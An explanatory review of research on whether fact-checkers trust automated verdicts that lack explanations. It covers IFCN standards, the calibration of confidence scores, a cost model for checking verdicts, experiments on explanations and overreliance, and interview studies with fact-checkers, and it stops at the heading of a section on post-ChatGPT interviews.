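# Whether fact-checkers will trust automated verdicts that come without explanations

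## How fact-checkers work and what an automated verdict is

Fact-checking means investigating claims that people make in public and publishing a finding with the evidence for it. It began in journalism, where some American news magazines have employed staff since the 1920s to check articles before publication (Micallef, Armacost and colleagues, *True or False*, 2022). Over the past twenty years, a separate profession has developed to check claims already in circulation, such as a minister's statistic, a viral video or a rumour on WhatsApp. By June 2026, fact-checking projects were active in 116 countries and 70 languages, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab census cited in PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026). The same census found that three outlets closed in 2025 for every one that opened.

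Automated fact-checking uses software to do one or more steps of this work, from finding claims to writing up the reasons for a conclusion. The conclusion is the verdict, such as "false", "misleading" or, for a picture, "likely AI-generated". Some systems return a verdict alone, or with only a confidence score, a percentage meant to show how likely the verdict is to be correct. Both count as unexplained verdicts. They fit poorly with fact-checkers' own work, which consists largely of giving reasons.

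### The four stages of a fact-check

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents. Following earlier research, they divided fact-checkers' work into four stages: choosing a claim, finding evidence, deciding a verdict and writing it up. Micallef and colleagues interviewed 21 fact-checkers in 19 countries and divided the middle of the process into more stages, but found much the same order everywhere.

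Fact-checkers start by choosing which claims to check, because there are far too many to check them all. One in Argentina told Micallef and colleagues that more than 300 reader requests can arrive in a day, and one in Mexico estimated that about half of what readers send is relevant. A fact-checking team first drops claims that nobody could verify, including opinions, then ranks the rest by how fast they are spreading and how much harm they might do. Several interviewees had come to distrust ranking by spread alone, since a claim can matter a great deal to a small group before it goes viral.

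Finding evidence is the core of the job, and fact-checkers want primary sources, such as court documents, official statements, raw datasets and original recordings. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that he gets migration statistics from migration officials rather than from a newspaper that cites them. A Ukrainian journalist avoids news articles as evidence because "media will provide interpretation". An American in the earlier interviews looked for video or audio of a quotation rather than relying on a transcript. Fact-checkers also call academics and doctors, sometimes choosing people who disagree with one another, and most try to give the person who made the claim a chance to answer. One fact-checker in Kyrgyzstan said the process usually takes two to three days but can take a month or more in the worst cases.

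The verdict is often a label such as "true", "false" or "half-true". Some organisations, including Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, publish a sentence or two instead, because many claims are partly right, or right but misleading. Several of the professional fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed had trouble explaining how they reach a verdict. They spoke of instinct but, when pressed, pointed to the evidence.

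Fact-checkers rarely settle a verdict on one person's instinct. Most of those in Micallef and colleagues' study put their reports through rounds of peer review, in which colleagues and editors check the sources, the process and whether the conclusion fits the body of the text. At one Nigerian organisation, at least three colleagues read each report before it is published. In larger organisations the editors usually assign the rating, while small teams decide together. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, described a similar arrangement in 2013, in which the writer recommends a ruling and a panel of at least three editors decides it. Anyone who brings an automated verdict to such a review should expect colleagues to ask how they know it is right.

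The last step is to write an article that sets out the claim, the verdict and how the fact-checker got from one to the other, with links. "Research can be chaotic", the director of a Polish organisation said, and the writer has to turn it into steps that a reader can follow. So even a human fact-checker's published explanation is a reconstruction, and it is valuable because somebody else can repeat the steps and check whether they reach the same verdict.

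### The norm of showing the work

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) has written this expectation into its code of principles. It grants signatory status to organisations that meet the code, after independent assessors have examined them against 31 criteria. In IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, as it stood in February 2026, the second principle begins: "Signatories want their readers to be able to verify findings themselves." Signatories must therefore "provide all sources in enough detail that readers can replicate their work", except when a source's personal security is at risk, in which case they give as much detail as they safely can.

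Under that principle, an applicant must use "the best available primary, not secondary, sources of evidence" where suitable ones exist, and explain when they do not. It must check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. Under the fourth principle, it must publish its methodology and include in each fact-check the relevant evidence that appears to support the claim as well as the evidence against it.

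None of the criteria mentions AI or automated tools, so how an unexplained verdict would fare under them is open to interpretation. A reader can sometimes repeat an automated check by uploading the same video to the same free website and getting the same label. One of the Polish fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues said her organisation avoids paid AI recognition tools so that readers can do this. But repeating the output does not verify the finding, because the reader still doesn't know what in the video produced it. IFCN planned a full review of the code for 2025 and 2026, partly to consider generative AI, according to *As threats grow, fact-checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*.

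### Where the machine verdict arises

Software for fact-checking follows the human stages fairly closely. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) described the sequence in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, a survey with a co-author from Full Fact. One kind of program scans speeches or posts and ranks sentences by how much they merit checking. Another looks for earlier fact-checks of the same claim, to avoid repeating work. A third then retrieves relevant documents and may extract the passages that bear on the claim.

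Up to this point the software only offers suggestions, and a bad one wastes a few minutes of the fact-checker's time. The automated verdict comes at the next step, which researchers call veracity prediction. A program takes the claim, usually along with some retrieved text, and assigns it to one of several fixed categories. In one well-known research task, the categories were that Wikipedia supports the claim, refutes it, or does not provide enough information. Mistakes are more serious at this step because, as Nakov and colleagues point out, publishing an incorrect fact-check could seriously damage an organisation's reputation.

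Programs reach a verdict in different ways. Some compare the claim with a reference that a person can also consult, such as an official table or a previous fact-check. Nakov and colleagues class these programs as explainable and consider them more useful to professionals. Others predict the verdict from the content of web pages, from how a post spread, or from the wording of the claim alone, in which case a fact-checker has no source document to consult.

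Even when automated systems use documents as evidence, these are often not the ones a fact-checker would choose. Warren and colleagues observe that the systems tend to draw on Wikipedia, news articles or existing fact-checks, and to assess each document separately, where a person would weigh one source against another. They also cite an analysis of the research literature in which only 31% of the papers that aimed to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence, which fact-checkers regard as central to their job.

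An explanation is what a system presents as the reason for its verdict, such as highlighted words, a written rationale or a record of its steps. This differs from the evidence, which is the documents, data or media the verdict is based on. In the classic sequence, the explanation comes last, if at all. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can write a verdict and a rationale together, and commercial search systems now often add links to sources.

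Separate tools called detectors judge whether an image, audio or video file was made or altered by AI. Fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed upload a file to a site such as Hive Moderation and get back a line like "Input is likely to contain AI-generated content — 99.9%". The verdict is about the file and may not settle the claim that accompanies it. A Greek fact-checker gave Micallef and colleagues the example of a photograph said to show Turkish soldiers crossing the Greek border the day before, when it might be five years old and come from Cameroon. A detector could correctly judge the photograph authentic even though the claim is false.

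### One claim in four forms

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, ran an experiment with 208 members of the public, using claims from professional fact-checking sites and verdicts from a mid-sized language model. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever generating as much energy as went into building it. The model returned "False" with a certainty of 31%, and the study's materials count that verdict as correct. Here is that verdict in four forms, which show how much its presentation can vary.

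| Form | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| Label only | False |
| Label with percentage | False, 31% certainty |
| Label with written rationale | False, with three numbered points: the claim comes from a distorted quotation; a windmill on a good site can repay its energy in three years or less; turbines produce more over their lifetime than their manufacture consumes |
| Label with evidence | False, with two documents to read: an earlier fact-check of a meme about the Canadian author Thomas Homer-Dixon, and a one-sentence finding on the energy used to make turbines |

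The simplest version in the experiment showed the label with the percentage, so no participant saw the label alone. Every participant could also open the two documents, and most did.

Warren and colleagues told participants that the percentage indicates how confident the system is that its verdict is correct, with 99% very high and 1% very low. By that definition, a "False" verdict with a score of 31% has a 69% chance of being wrong. A sensible reader might conclude that the claim is probably true and wonder why the system answered "False".

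The number cannot be the probability of the most likely label. The method in the study's appendix uses three candidate labels, "True", "False" and "not enough information", and three probabilities that add up to 100% cannot all be below 33.3%. What the researchers computed was the entropy of the three probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

*u* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃)

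Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it peaks at log 3 when each of the three labels has a third. The appendix does not give the formula for converting entropy to a percentage, but one simple conversion would be 1 − *u*/log 3, where *u* is the entropy. If a model gave 72% to "False", 20% to "True" and 8% to "not enough information", its certainty under that formula would be 31%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a low certainty score could come from a model that gave "False" more than three times the probability of "True". Fact-checkers already have trouble interpreting the scores from their current tools. One of those interviewed in 2025 asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?"

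The documents reveal a different problem, which neither the label nor the percentage would show. According to the first document, a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as went into it, and the claim is only that a windmill *could* fail to do so. Taken literally, the claim is arguably defensible, and "misleading" might suit it better than "False". The written rationale also mentions badly placed windmills, but then argues against the stronger claim that *all* windmills never generate enough energy. A reader who sees only the rationale could easily miss this change.

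### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is acting on the system's output, which researchers measure by observing what people do. The windmill experiment measured trust with a ten-item questionnaire about whether the system seemed competent, honest and safe to depend on, and reliance by whether participants chose "Use AI prediction" over "Do more research".

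Trusting advice is different from following it. A driver in a strange city at night may follow her phone's directions despite having a low opinion of them, because she has no map. On her way to work, she may ignore directions she thinks are excellent because she already knows the way.

Overreliance is accepting a machine verdict that is wrong. For another claim in the same experiment, that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics, the model returned "True" with 73% certainty. Yet the first document it was given, a page by a company that sells plastic-free tea, contains the words "not all tea bags". Anyone who accepted that verdict overrelied on the system. Underreliance is rejecting a verdict that is right, such as dismissing the windmill verdict because of its 31% certainty. A person who went by the percentages alone would have got both cases wrong. Calibrated reliance means accepting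 verdicts when they are likely to be right and checking or rejecting them when they are not.

These definitions need some care when applied to professionals. If a fact-checker gets a correct "False" from a machine and then spends two days confirming it, by the experiment's measure she has not relied on the system. She has lost time, but she has also done what the IFCN code requires, since whether or not the machine was right, she needs sources to publish.

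Whether fact-checkers will trust unexplained verdicts is better treated as three questions. The first is whether they say they trust them, which interviews and surveys can answer. The second is whether they use them, which requires evidence of what they do at work, because people's behavior can differ from their stated opinions. The third is whether they should use them. That depends on how often the verdicts are right about the claims and media that fact-checkers actually handle, and on whether fact-checkers catch more of the machine's mistakes when they have its reasons than when they have only its label.

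## What an explanation could add to a verdict

Fact-checkers have to publish the reasons for their verdicts. If a system gives only a label and a percentage, someone still has to do the research before the article can run. This is the simplest argument for explanations, and it holds however accurate the system is.

But fact-checkers also make many decisions that they never publish, such as which of several hundred reader requests to open, or whether to set a video aside as probably genuine. For these decisions they need to know how likely a verdict is to be right, though they may not need the reasons for it, just as people rely on thermometers without knowing how they work.

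### Trusting an instrument for its record

Philosophers have had this argument about medicine, where nobody can follow how some "black box" diagnostic programs reach their results. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that people have good reason to believe a result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time. In their example, hospital staff use a program to calculate doses of chemotherapy. The staff can reasonably believe that a dose is correct because a reliable program produced it, even if none of them could explain how.

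The staff do need evidence that the program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four kinds from earlier work on computer simulations: tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result is not a quirk of the model, a history of successful or failed use, and the judgement of experts in the field. They doubt that making the program transparent would add as much as people expect. Suppose a second program draws a heatmap of the features behind the first program's diagnosis. The doctor must now trust that the heatmap reflects what the first program did, and the second program is opaque too.

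People trust paracetamol even though researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that people trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. They add that understanding can also destroy trust, as with a transparent and otherwise fair program for allocating donor organs that lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. The philosopher Alex London, quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argues that careful testing matters most where knowledge of causes is incomplete, and that patients suffer when doctors put explanation above testing.

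Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, replied that a program can be reliable in one place and time but not in another. They imagined one that has learned to diagnose more serious cancers in patients who live near a toxic factory. When the factory closes, the extra risk disappears, but the program keeps making diagnoses as before, and some patients have surgery they don't need. Doctors would struggle to notice, because unnecessary treatment is hard to identify afterwards. Véliz and colleagues also pointed out that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information.

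Durán and Jongsma themselves do not say that a reliable result is enough to act on. If a program detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms, though both may believe the result. The gap between believing a result and acting on it is wider for a fact-checker, who could rightly believe that a video is fake because an excellent detector flagged it and still have nothing to publish. Explanations may help close this gap even if they are imperfect. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an explanation that only approximates how a program reached its result can still help doctors justify a decision.

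### The missing record on new claims

The objection about time and place is stronger in fact-checking than in medicine, where next year's tumours will look much like last year's. A new claim may be about a war that has just begun, or rest on a video from a generator released after the detector's training ended. People who make fakes can also test them on public detectors and release the ones that pass.

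A good record on old claims may also overstate how well a system will handle new ones. In the windmill example from Warren and colleagues, one of the two documents behind the verdict was an earlier fact-check. A system that can find a professional's answer has an easier job than one checking a claim that nobody has investigated.

A newsroom could build the record it needs by logging each machine verdict on the day it arrives and comparing it with the team's own finding after the investigation. The investigators should not see the machine's verdict first, or their findings may drift towards it. Until somebody has tested a particular system this way, on the sort of claims the newsroom handles, reliabilism gives fact-checkers a good reason to demand testing but little reason to believe the system's verdicts.

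### Reading a confidence score

A confidence score might seem to do some of this work, since it is meant to show when to believe the system. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of the verdicts scored 80%, about 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level:

P(verdict is correct | score = *s*) = *s*

Nobody can tell from a single verdict whether a score is calibrated. That requires counting how many verdicts turned out to be right among a large number with similar scores. Even a calibrated score may not be useful. A system that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which fifth of its verdicts are wrong. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept measures of uncertainty as a further sign of reliability, but agree that such measures are not enough on their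 own to earn trust.

Calibration can also fail when the mix of material changes. Suppose a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic items is given two batches of 1,000 items.

| | 50 fakes in 1,000 | 500 fakes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 47.5 | 475 |
| Authentic items flagged | 47.5 | 25 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 5% |
| Fakes missed | 2.5 | 25 |
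| Share of unflagged items that are fake | 0.3% | 5% |

The detector is identical in both columns. Only the base rate differs, meaning the share of fakes in the batch. If *b* is the base rate, the chance that a flagged item really is fake is

0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*))

A developer who tested this detector on a collection in which half the videos were fake could accurately print "95%" beside every flag. In a newsroom where one video in twenty is fake, the same flag would be wrong half the time. It would still raise the chance that a video is fake from 5% to 50%, which is enough to justify checking that video first, but not enough to call it fake. A fact-checker may also have no idea what share of her queue is fake, particularly in the week of an election or a war.

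### When a check is worth its cost

How sure should a fact-checker be before she accepts a verdict without checking it? Suppose the verdict has a probability *p* of being right, a published error costs *L*, and a check costs *k* and always finds the error. Accepting the verdict unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Checking it costs *k*. Accepting is therefore cheaper only when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *k*, which means

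*p* > 1 − *k*/*L*

If an error is as bad as losing 100 hours of work and a check takes two hours, a fact-checker should be at least 98% confident in a verdict before accepting it unchecked. An explanation that cuts the check to half an hour raises that threshold to 99.5%.

Suppose a verdict has a 99% chance of being right. Without an explanation, accepting it blindly loses the fact-checker one hour on average and checking it takes two, so blind acceptance is the better choice. If an explanation cuts the check to half an hour, checking becomes the better choice, even though the verdict is no more likely to be right. A good explanation can therefore reduce blind acceptance by making checks faster, which is almost the opposite of the common idea that explanations work by winning people's trust.

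These thresholds are hard for the detector in the table to meet. About 72% of the items in the queue would have to be fake for one of its flags to have a 98% chance of being right, and about 91% for a 99.5% chance.

The rule judges a decision by what the fact-checker could know when she made it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this strategy-graded reliance. They prefer it to the more common outcome-graded reliance, which counts every acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance, however likely the answer was to be right. A fact-checker who accepts 100 verdicts, each 99% likely to be right, should expect to publish one error. If each check would have taken two hours, she saves 200 hours and loses 100 to the error, so by the rule she has chosen well. Editors who find this unacceptable are treating an error as a loss of more than 100 hours.

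The rule also assumes that she knows *p*, but estimating *p* takes a long record of verdicts. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 2%, a team would need about 150 logged verdicts with no mistakes, and about 600 for an error rate below 0.5%. A team that logs five verdicts a week would take more than two years to collect 600, and the developer may well have changed the system by then.

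*L* also depends on the kind of error. Calling a politician's genuine recording a fake may do far more damage than missing a fake, and if *L* is 1,000, the two-hour check is worth doing until the verdict is 99.8% likely to be right. The rule also leaves out the work of finding the right verdict after the check exposes an error. Counting that work lowers the threshold a little.

The rule has a more basic problem when applied to published fact-checks, because it values a check only for the errors it catches. A fact-checker needs sources for the article anyway, so she can't skip the research whatever the value of *p*. The rule fits the earlier decisions better, where *L* might be the harm from dropping a video that turns out to be a damaging fake. For the article itself, the value of the explanation is the hour and a half it saves.

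The riskiest assumption is that the check always finds the error. If it finds only a share *d* of errors, checking beats blind acceptance only when *p* is below 1 − *k*/(*dL*). Suppose the half-hour check finds one error in five. For a verdict with a 90% chance of being right, the expected loss is then half an hour of checking plus eight hours from missed errors, while the full check takes two hours. With these numbers, the quick check is never the best option unless it finds more than a quarter of the errors. But a fact-checker who believes she has checked properly won't know that she needs to redo it.

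Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found something like this in a related task. Participants judged whether answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles were correct, and about 30% were wrong. Participants had either the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation written by a language model. The paragraphs and the explanations both made people faster. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more of the errors. The researchers had told the model to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one. This is a harsh test of explanations, but it is relevant because a rationale that a system writes to support its own verdict has much the same purpose.

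### Explanations that let a person verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If software reports only that a maze has a way out, a person can believe it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the software also draws the path, anyone can quickly check whether it crosses a wall, even if finding the path is slow.

Most explanations that researchers have tested do not help a reader check whether the program's answer is right. A common type highlights the words or data that most influenced the program. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects before concluding that the film was terrible. A program labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the program, but a reader who looks only at them will agree with the wrong answer.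 Highlighting works much better for a question such as where Einstein was born, if the program highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In 24 it did not. In 21 of those, people working with the AI did not outperform whichever did better alone, the AI or people. In the other three they did, but they did equally well without the explanations. In all five results where people could verify the answer, people working with the AI outperformed both. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when the outcomes were already public, so the pattern is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it.

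Like the highlighted film review, a heatmap over the suspicious parts of a photograph shows a fact-checker where the detector found something, but she can't tell from the colours whether a generator made those pixels. A link to the same photograph on a website from five years earlier is more like the path through the maze. She can open it, check the date and publish the link.

A good path proves only that the exit can be reached. If the path crosses a wall, the software's answer is unsupported, but there may still be another way out. Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where the software must say which is closest. A path to the recommended exit doesn't settle this, because the person also needs to see the best paths to the other two. Many disputed claims are similar, because a document that supports "false" doesn't rule out a better document that supports "true".

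Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the system really reached its verdict, therefore matters less than it might seem for a single decision. If a language model labels a claim false for reasons nobody can recover, then finds a court record that proves the claim false, the fact-checker can use that record to check the verdict. Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a judge's written opinion without trying to discover the judge's actual motives. Faithfulness matters more when a fact-checker is deciding whether to trust the system next time, because a good document supporting one verdict is little evidence of how the system will handle other claims.

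Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the role of effort using mazes. In five studies, 731 online participants had to pick the true exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

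When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. This fits the checking rule, since harder mazes take longer to check. Showing the path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but in the hard ones, on a 50-by-50 grid, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw it. The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the path out as "left, up, right, up", people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. When the line showing the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version.

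In another of the studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The larger reward raised *L* in the rule, and people checked more. The results suggest that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, which is encouraging for professionals, who have much more than 50 cents at stake.

Mistakes are easy to spot in mazes, though, because everyone can recognize a wall and the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A language model's rationale for a wrong verdict may contain no visible mistake, since it may cite a real document and leave out the one that matters.

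### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes leaving out the verdict. He asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, and three chose Bluster.

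Most AI tools that explain themselves argue for their own answer, as Bluster does. Miller thinks this encourages people to fixate on that answer. His alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, shows evidence for and against each possible answer, though it may rule out the unlikely ones first. In his mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the software narrows seven conditions to three. For one of them, a type of skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against.

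For the windmill claim, such a tool would replace "False, 31%" with two short lists. One would give the evidence against the claim, that a well-placed turbine quickly generates as much energy as it took to build, and the other would give the evidence for it, that a badly placed turbine may never do so. That would give a fact-checker a start on the article, which has to cover the evidence on both sides.

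Miller intends his approach for important decisions that come up fairly rarely, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Those conditions fit a published fact-check but are a poor match for sorting 300 reader requests. He also admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach will probably take more mental effort.

Experiments have given the idea mixed support. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when they saw evidence for and against each option than when they saw a recommendation. They relied less on the machine, but were slightly more likely to reject its help when it was right.

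Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no such gain in accuracy. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with additional information, and some could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the recommendations changed how much evidence people required before they said yes.

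Benk and Miller separated these two things with signal detection theory, a method for telling skill apart from willingness to say yes. If *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones that she accepts, and *Z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve, then

skill: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Someone who accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones has a skill of about 1.7 and a threshold of zero. Someone who accepts 90% and 35% has almost the same skill but a threshold of about −0.45, so she misses fewer real themes but makes more false accusations. In the experiment, a bare recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no help, and a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly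 the same threshold as those with no help, but they took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those with a bare recommendation.

If fact-checkers respond in the same way, a detector's verdict of "fake" could lead them to condemn a video on weaker evidence than they would otherwise require, and a plausible explanation might do nothing to correct this. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the effect, because participants who knew more about the task performed better but did not set different thresholds. This is weak evidence about professionals, since the participants came from an online panel and skill at word puzzles is very different from skill at fact-checking.

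## Interview studies on whether fact-checkers accept automation

Experiments with the public reveal little about professional fact-checkers' attitudes, and most of what is known about those attitudes comes from interviews. Between 2018 and 2023, at least six research groups published interviews that touched on automated verdicts, all conducted before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When participants talked about AI, they usually meant programs that ranked posts, matched claims to earlier fact-checks or looked up official statistics. Their predictions about what software could never do are now mostly outdated. Their reasons for wanting to see how a program reached its verdict have held up better, because they have more to do with fact-checking than with the state of the software.

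### Early doubts about full automation

*Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking* (Graves, 2018) draws on interviews with an unstated number of fact-checkers and computer scientists. Both groups thought software would help people find and investigate claims long before it could settle them. Programs did fairly well with statements that name a thing, a property and a number, such as "Lesotho has a population of 2 million", but struggled with "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa". In one experiment on the simpler kind of claim, a program using Wikipedia as its trusted source was correct about 25% of the time. Andreas Vlachos, a computer scientist whose student led that work, did not expect to match professional fact-checkers "in the next 5 or 10 years at least".

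Any current chatbot can interpret the sentence about Lesotho, so this part of the case against automation is out of date. An example from Mevan Babakar of Full Fact holds up better. Britain's murder rate appears to jump in 2003 because officials recorded a serial killer's victims that year. A program would find the correct figure, and that figure would match a claim that murder had suddenly surged.

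Full Fact's *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020) draws on interviews with 19 fact-checking organisations around the world in February and March 2020. Facebook funded the research, and Full Fact, which builds automated tools, was one of the 19. The interviewees disagreed about what "automated fact-checking" meant. Some pictured software helping with separate steps, and others pictured a robot doing the whole job at once. One interviewee called it "the future", and another could not imagine a world with it.

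The fact-checkers agreed only that machines would not replace people soon. Ellinika Hoaxes, in Greece, said that machines could not recognise satire. Rappler, in the Philippines, said that its own staff struggled with sources on microfilm. Factnameh, which covers Iran, said that some official data existed only as pictures of pages. Organisations working in Arabic, Turkish and Indian languages doubted that the software could read their languages well enough. Language models have since become much better at recognising satire and at reading languages other than English, but they still can't look up records that are not online.

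These organisations also wanted some machine judgements, including software to flag videos that have probably been altered. Full Fact also described Forensia, a paid-for app from Argentina's national research council that compares a recording with genuine samples of a politician's voice and returns a probability. That is an unexplained verdict, although Forensia's advice to fact-checkers was to combine it with other kinds of evidence.

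### Openness with conditions

Micallef and colleagues asked their 21 participants about AI directly, and 14 were sceptical that it could automate fact-checking. An Australian participant called the work "subjective and nuanced". A Latvian participant had seen algorithms produce racist posts and did not necessarily trust the technology. Participants who already used AI tools also doubted that software would ever match a person.

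Even so, most participants were open to AI tools that are transparent about how they work and give a clear rationale for their results. A fact-checker in Kyrgyzstan said that a computer doing this work would have to show how it had investigated the claim, which sources it had consulted and why it had chosen its rating.

A system could meet some of these demands and fail others. A list of sources would let a fact-checker open the documents, and the reasoning would show how they are supposed to support the rating. But if the reasoning is unfaithful, the fact-checker still won't know how the system actually checked the claim.

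The finding is also less definite than it looks, because Micallef and colleagues did not report how many people "most" was, and people who are open to AI tools may not accept machine verdicts. The man in Kyrgyzstan was clearly talking about a computer that rates claims, but others may have been thinking of software that only finds claims to check.

Juneja and Mitra (2022), in *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, found that fact-checkers accepted AI for monitoring social media but not for deciding whether a claim was true. They interviewed 26 people from 16 organisations and teams in Africa, Asia, Europe and North America between November 2020 and September 2021. The participants included editors, social media managers and people who campaign for better public data. One wanted AI to produce a curated list of suspicious posts, but was not yet prepared to let "any algorithm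 or any AI" decide which of them were true. Juneja and Mitra attributed the difference to the stakes, which are lower for a suggestion than for a verdict.

A curated list also contains machine judgements. Facebook gave its partner organisations a queue of posts that might contain misinformation. One participant distrusted it because "algorithms hide a lot of stuff", and thought fact-checkers or other independent organisations should compile the list instead. A fact-checker can dismiss a bad suggestion in a minute, but she can't see the posts the program left out. Fact-checkers who accept AI for monitoring therefore also accept unexplained judgements about what deserves their attention, perhaps because they still investigate each claim themselves.

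Another participant, who did editorial and advocacy work in Kenya, said he would be willing to use an automated tool if he could see how it reached its conclusion. His team would check that the tool had not taken its sources out of context, and would then be "in a position to say let's check it". A well-explained verdict would therefore lead his team to investigate for themselves, which would not count as relying on the system by the measure used in the windmill experiment.

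For *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues interviewed four fact-checkers, two news editors and two data scientists at Full Fact and a large British news organisation in late 2021. The interviewees thought that software could check a claim about the inflation rate against the official figure, but that such claims were a tiny part of what they dealt with.

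One of the data scientists, who built tools at Full Fact, saw a risk of producing a black box that nobody would really trust "without a lot of experience". To him, explaining a result meant giving fact-checkers quotations, extracts and links to primary sources, and he did not want to reduce the evidence to a number. His remark about experience is compatible with Durán and Jongsma's view of medical software, that a good record can earn trust without explanations. But he was not a fact-checker himself and was describing what fact-checkers would want.

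### Opaque tools in ordinary use

Fact-checkers in the Nordic countries seemed less troubled by opaque software. For *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers*, Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 people, most of them at small organisations in Norway, Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Dierickx and Lindén (2023) then published *Journalism and Fact-Checking Technologies*, an analysis centred on 14 fact-checkers, three of them from Belgium, and three newsroom managers. They also spoke to a research and development manager at the French news agency AFP.

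Participants rated usefulness and trustworthiness as the most important qualities in a tool, and pleasure of use as the least. "If I don't trust the tool, I will not use it", one said. They welcomed automation for tedious work such as monitoring social media, if a person stayed in charge. These findings resemble those of the earlier studies, but Dierickx and Lindén also concluded that a system's opacity was no obstacle to using it as long as it worked well.

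One example was Facebook's queue of posts to check. "A huge algorithm runs it. We don't know how", said a Danish manager. Fact-checkers criticised the lack of explanation but used the queue anyway. Facebook was paying organisations to check the posts, so this is weak evidence that fact-checkers trusted the queue. It does show that they will work with an unexplained system when they have a good enough reason.

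Some participants did not know whether their tools used AI. A fact-checker in Belgium said, "We don't always know what's behind the tool". People who do not realise that a program is making judgements are unlikely to ask for an explanation, even if they strongly believe in transparency.

The tools that participants reported using suggest that opacity matters less when fact-checkers can check the result themselves. About 41% used TinEye, a search engine that finds other copies of a picture online, and about 6% used Deepware, which scans videos for signs of AI manipulation. Few TinEye users could explain how it matches pictures, but they don't need to, because they can open the older page and compare the two pictures. Deepware gives users a judgement about the file that they can't check by looking. The AFP manager made a similar distinction, saying that trust depends on the tool and that forensic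 tools which give "a kind of verdict" were still complicated because their results need human interpretation.

Fact-checkers may put up with an opaque process when they can verify its output and ask for an explanation when they cannot, which could reconcile the Nordic findings with those of Micallef and colleagues. The gap between 41% and 6% only weakly supports this explanation, because convincing AI videos were much rarer in early 2022 and fact-checkers had less need to scan for them.

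### Interviews since ChatGPT

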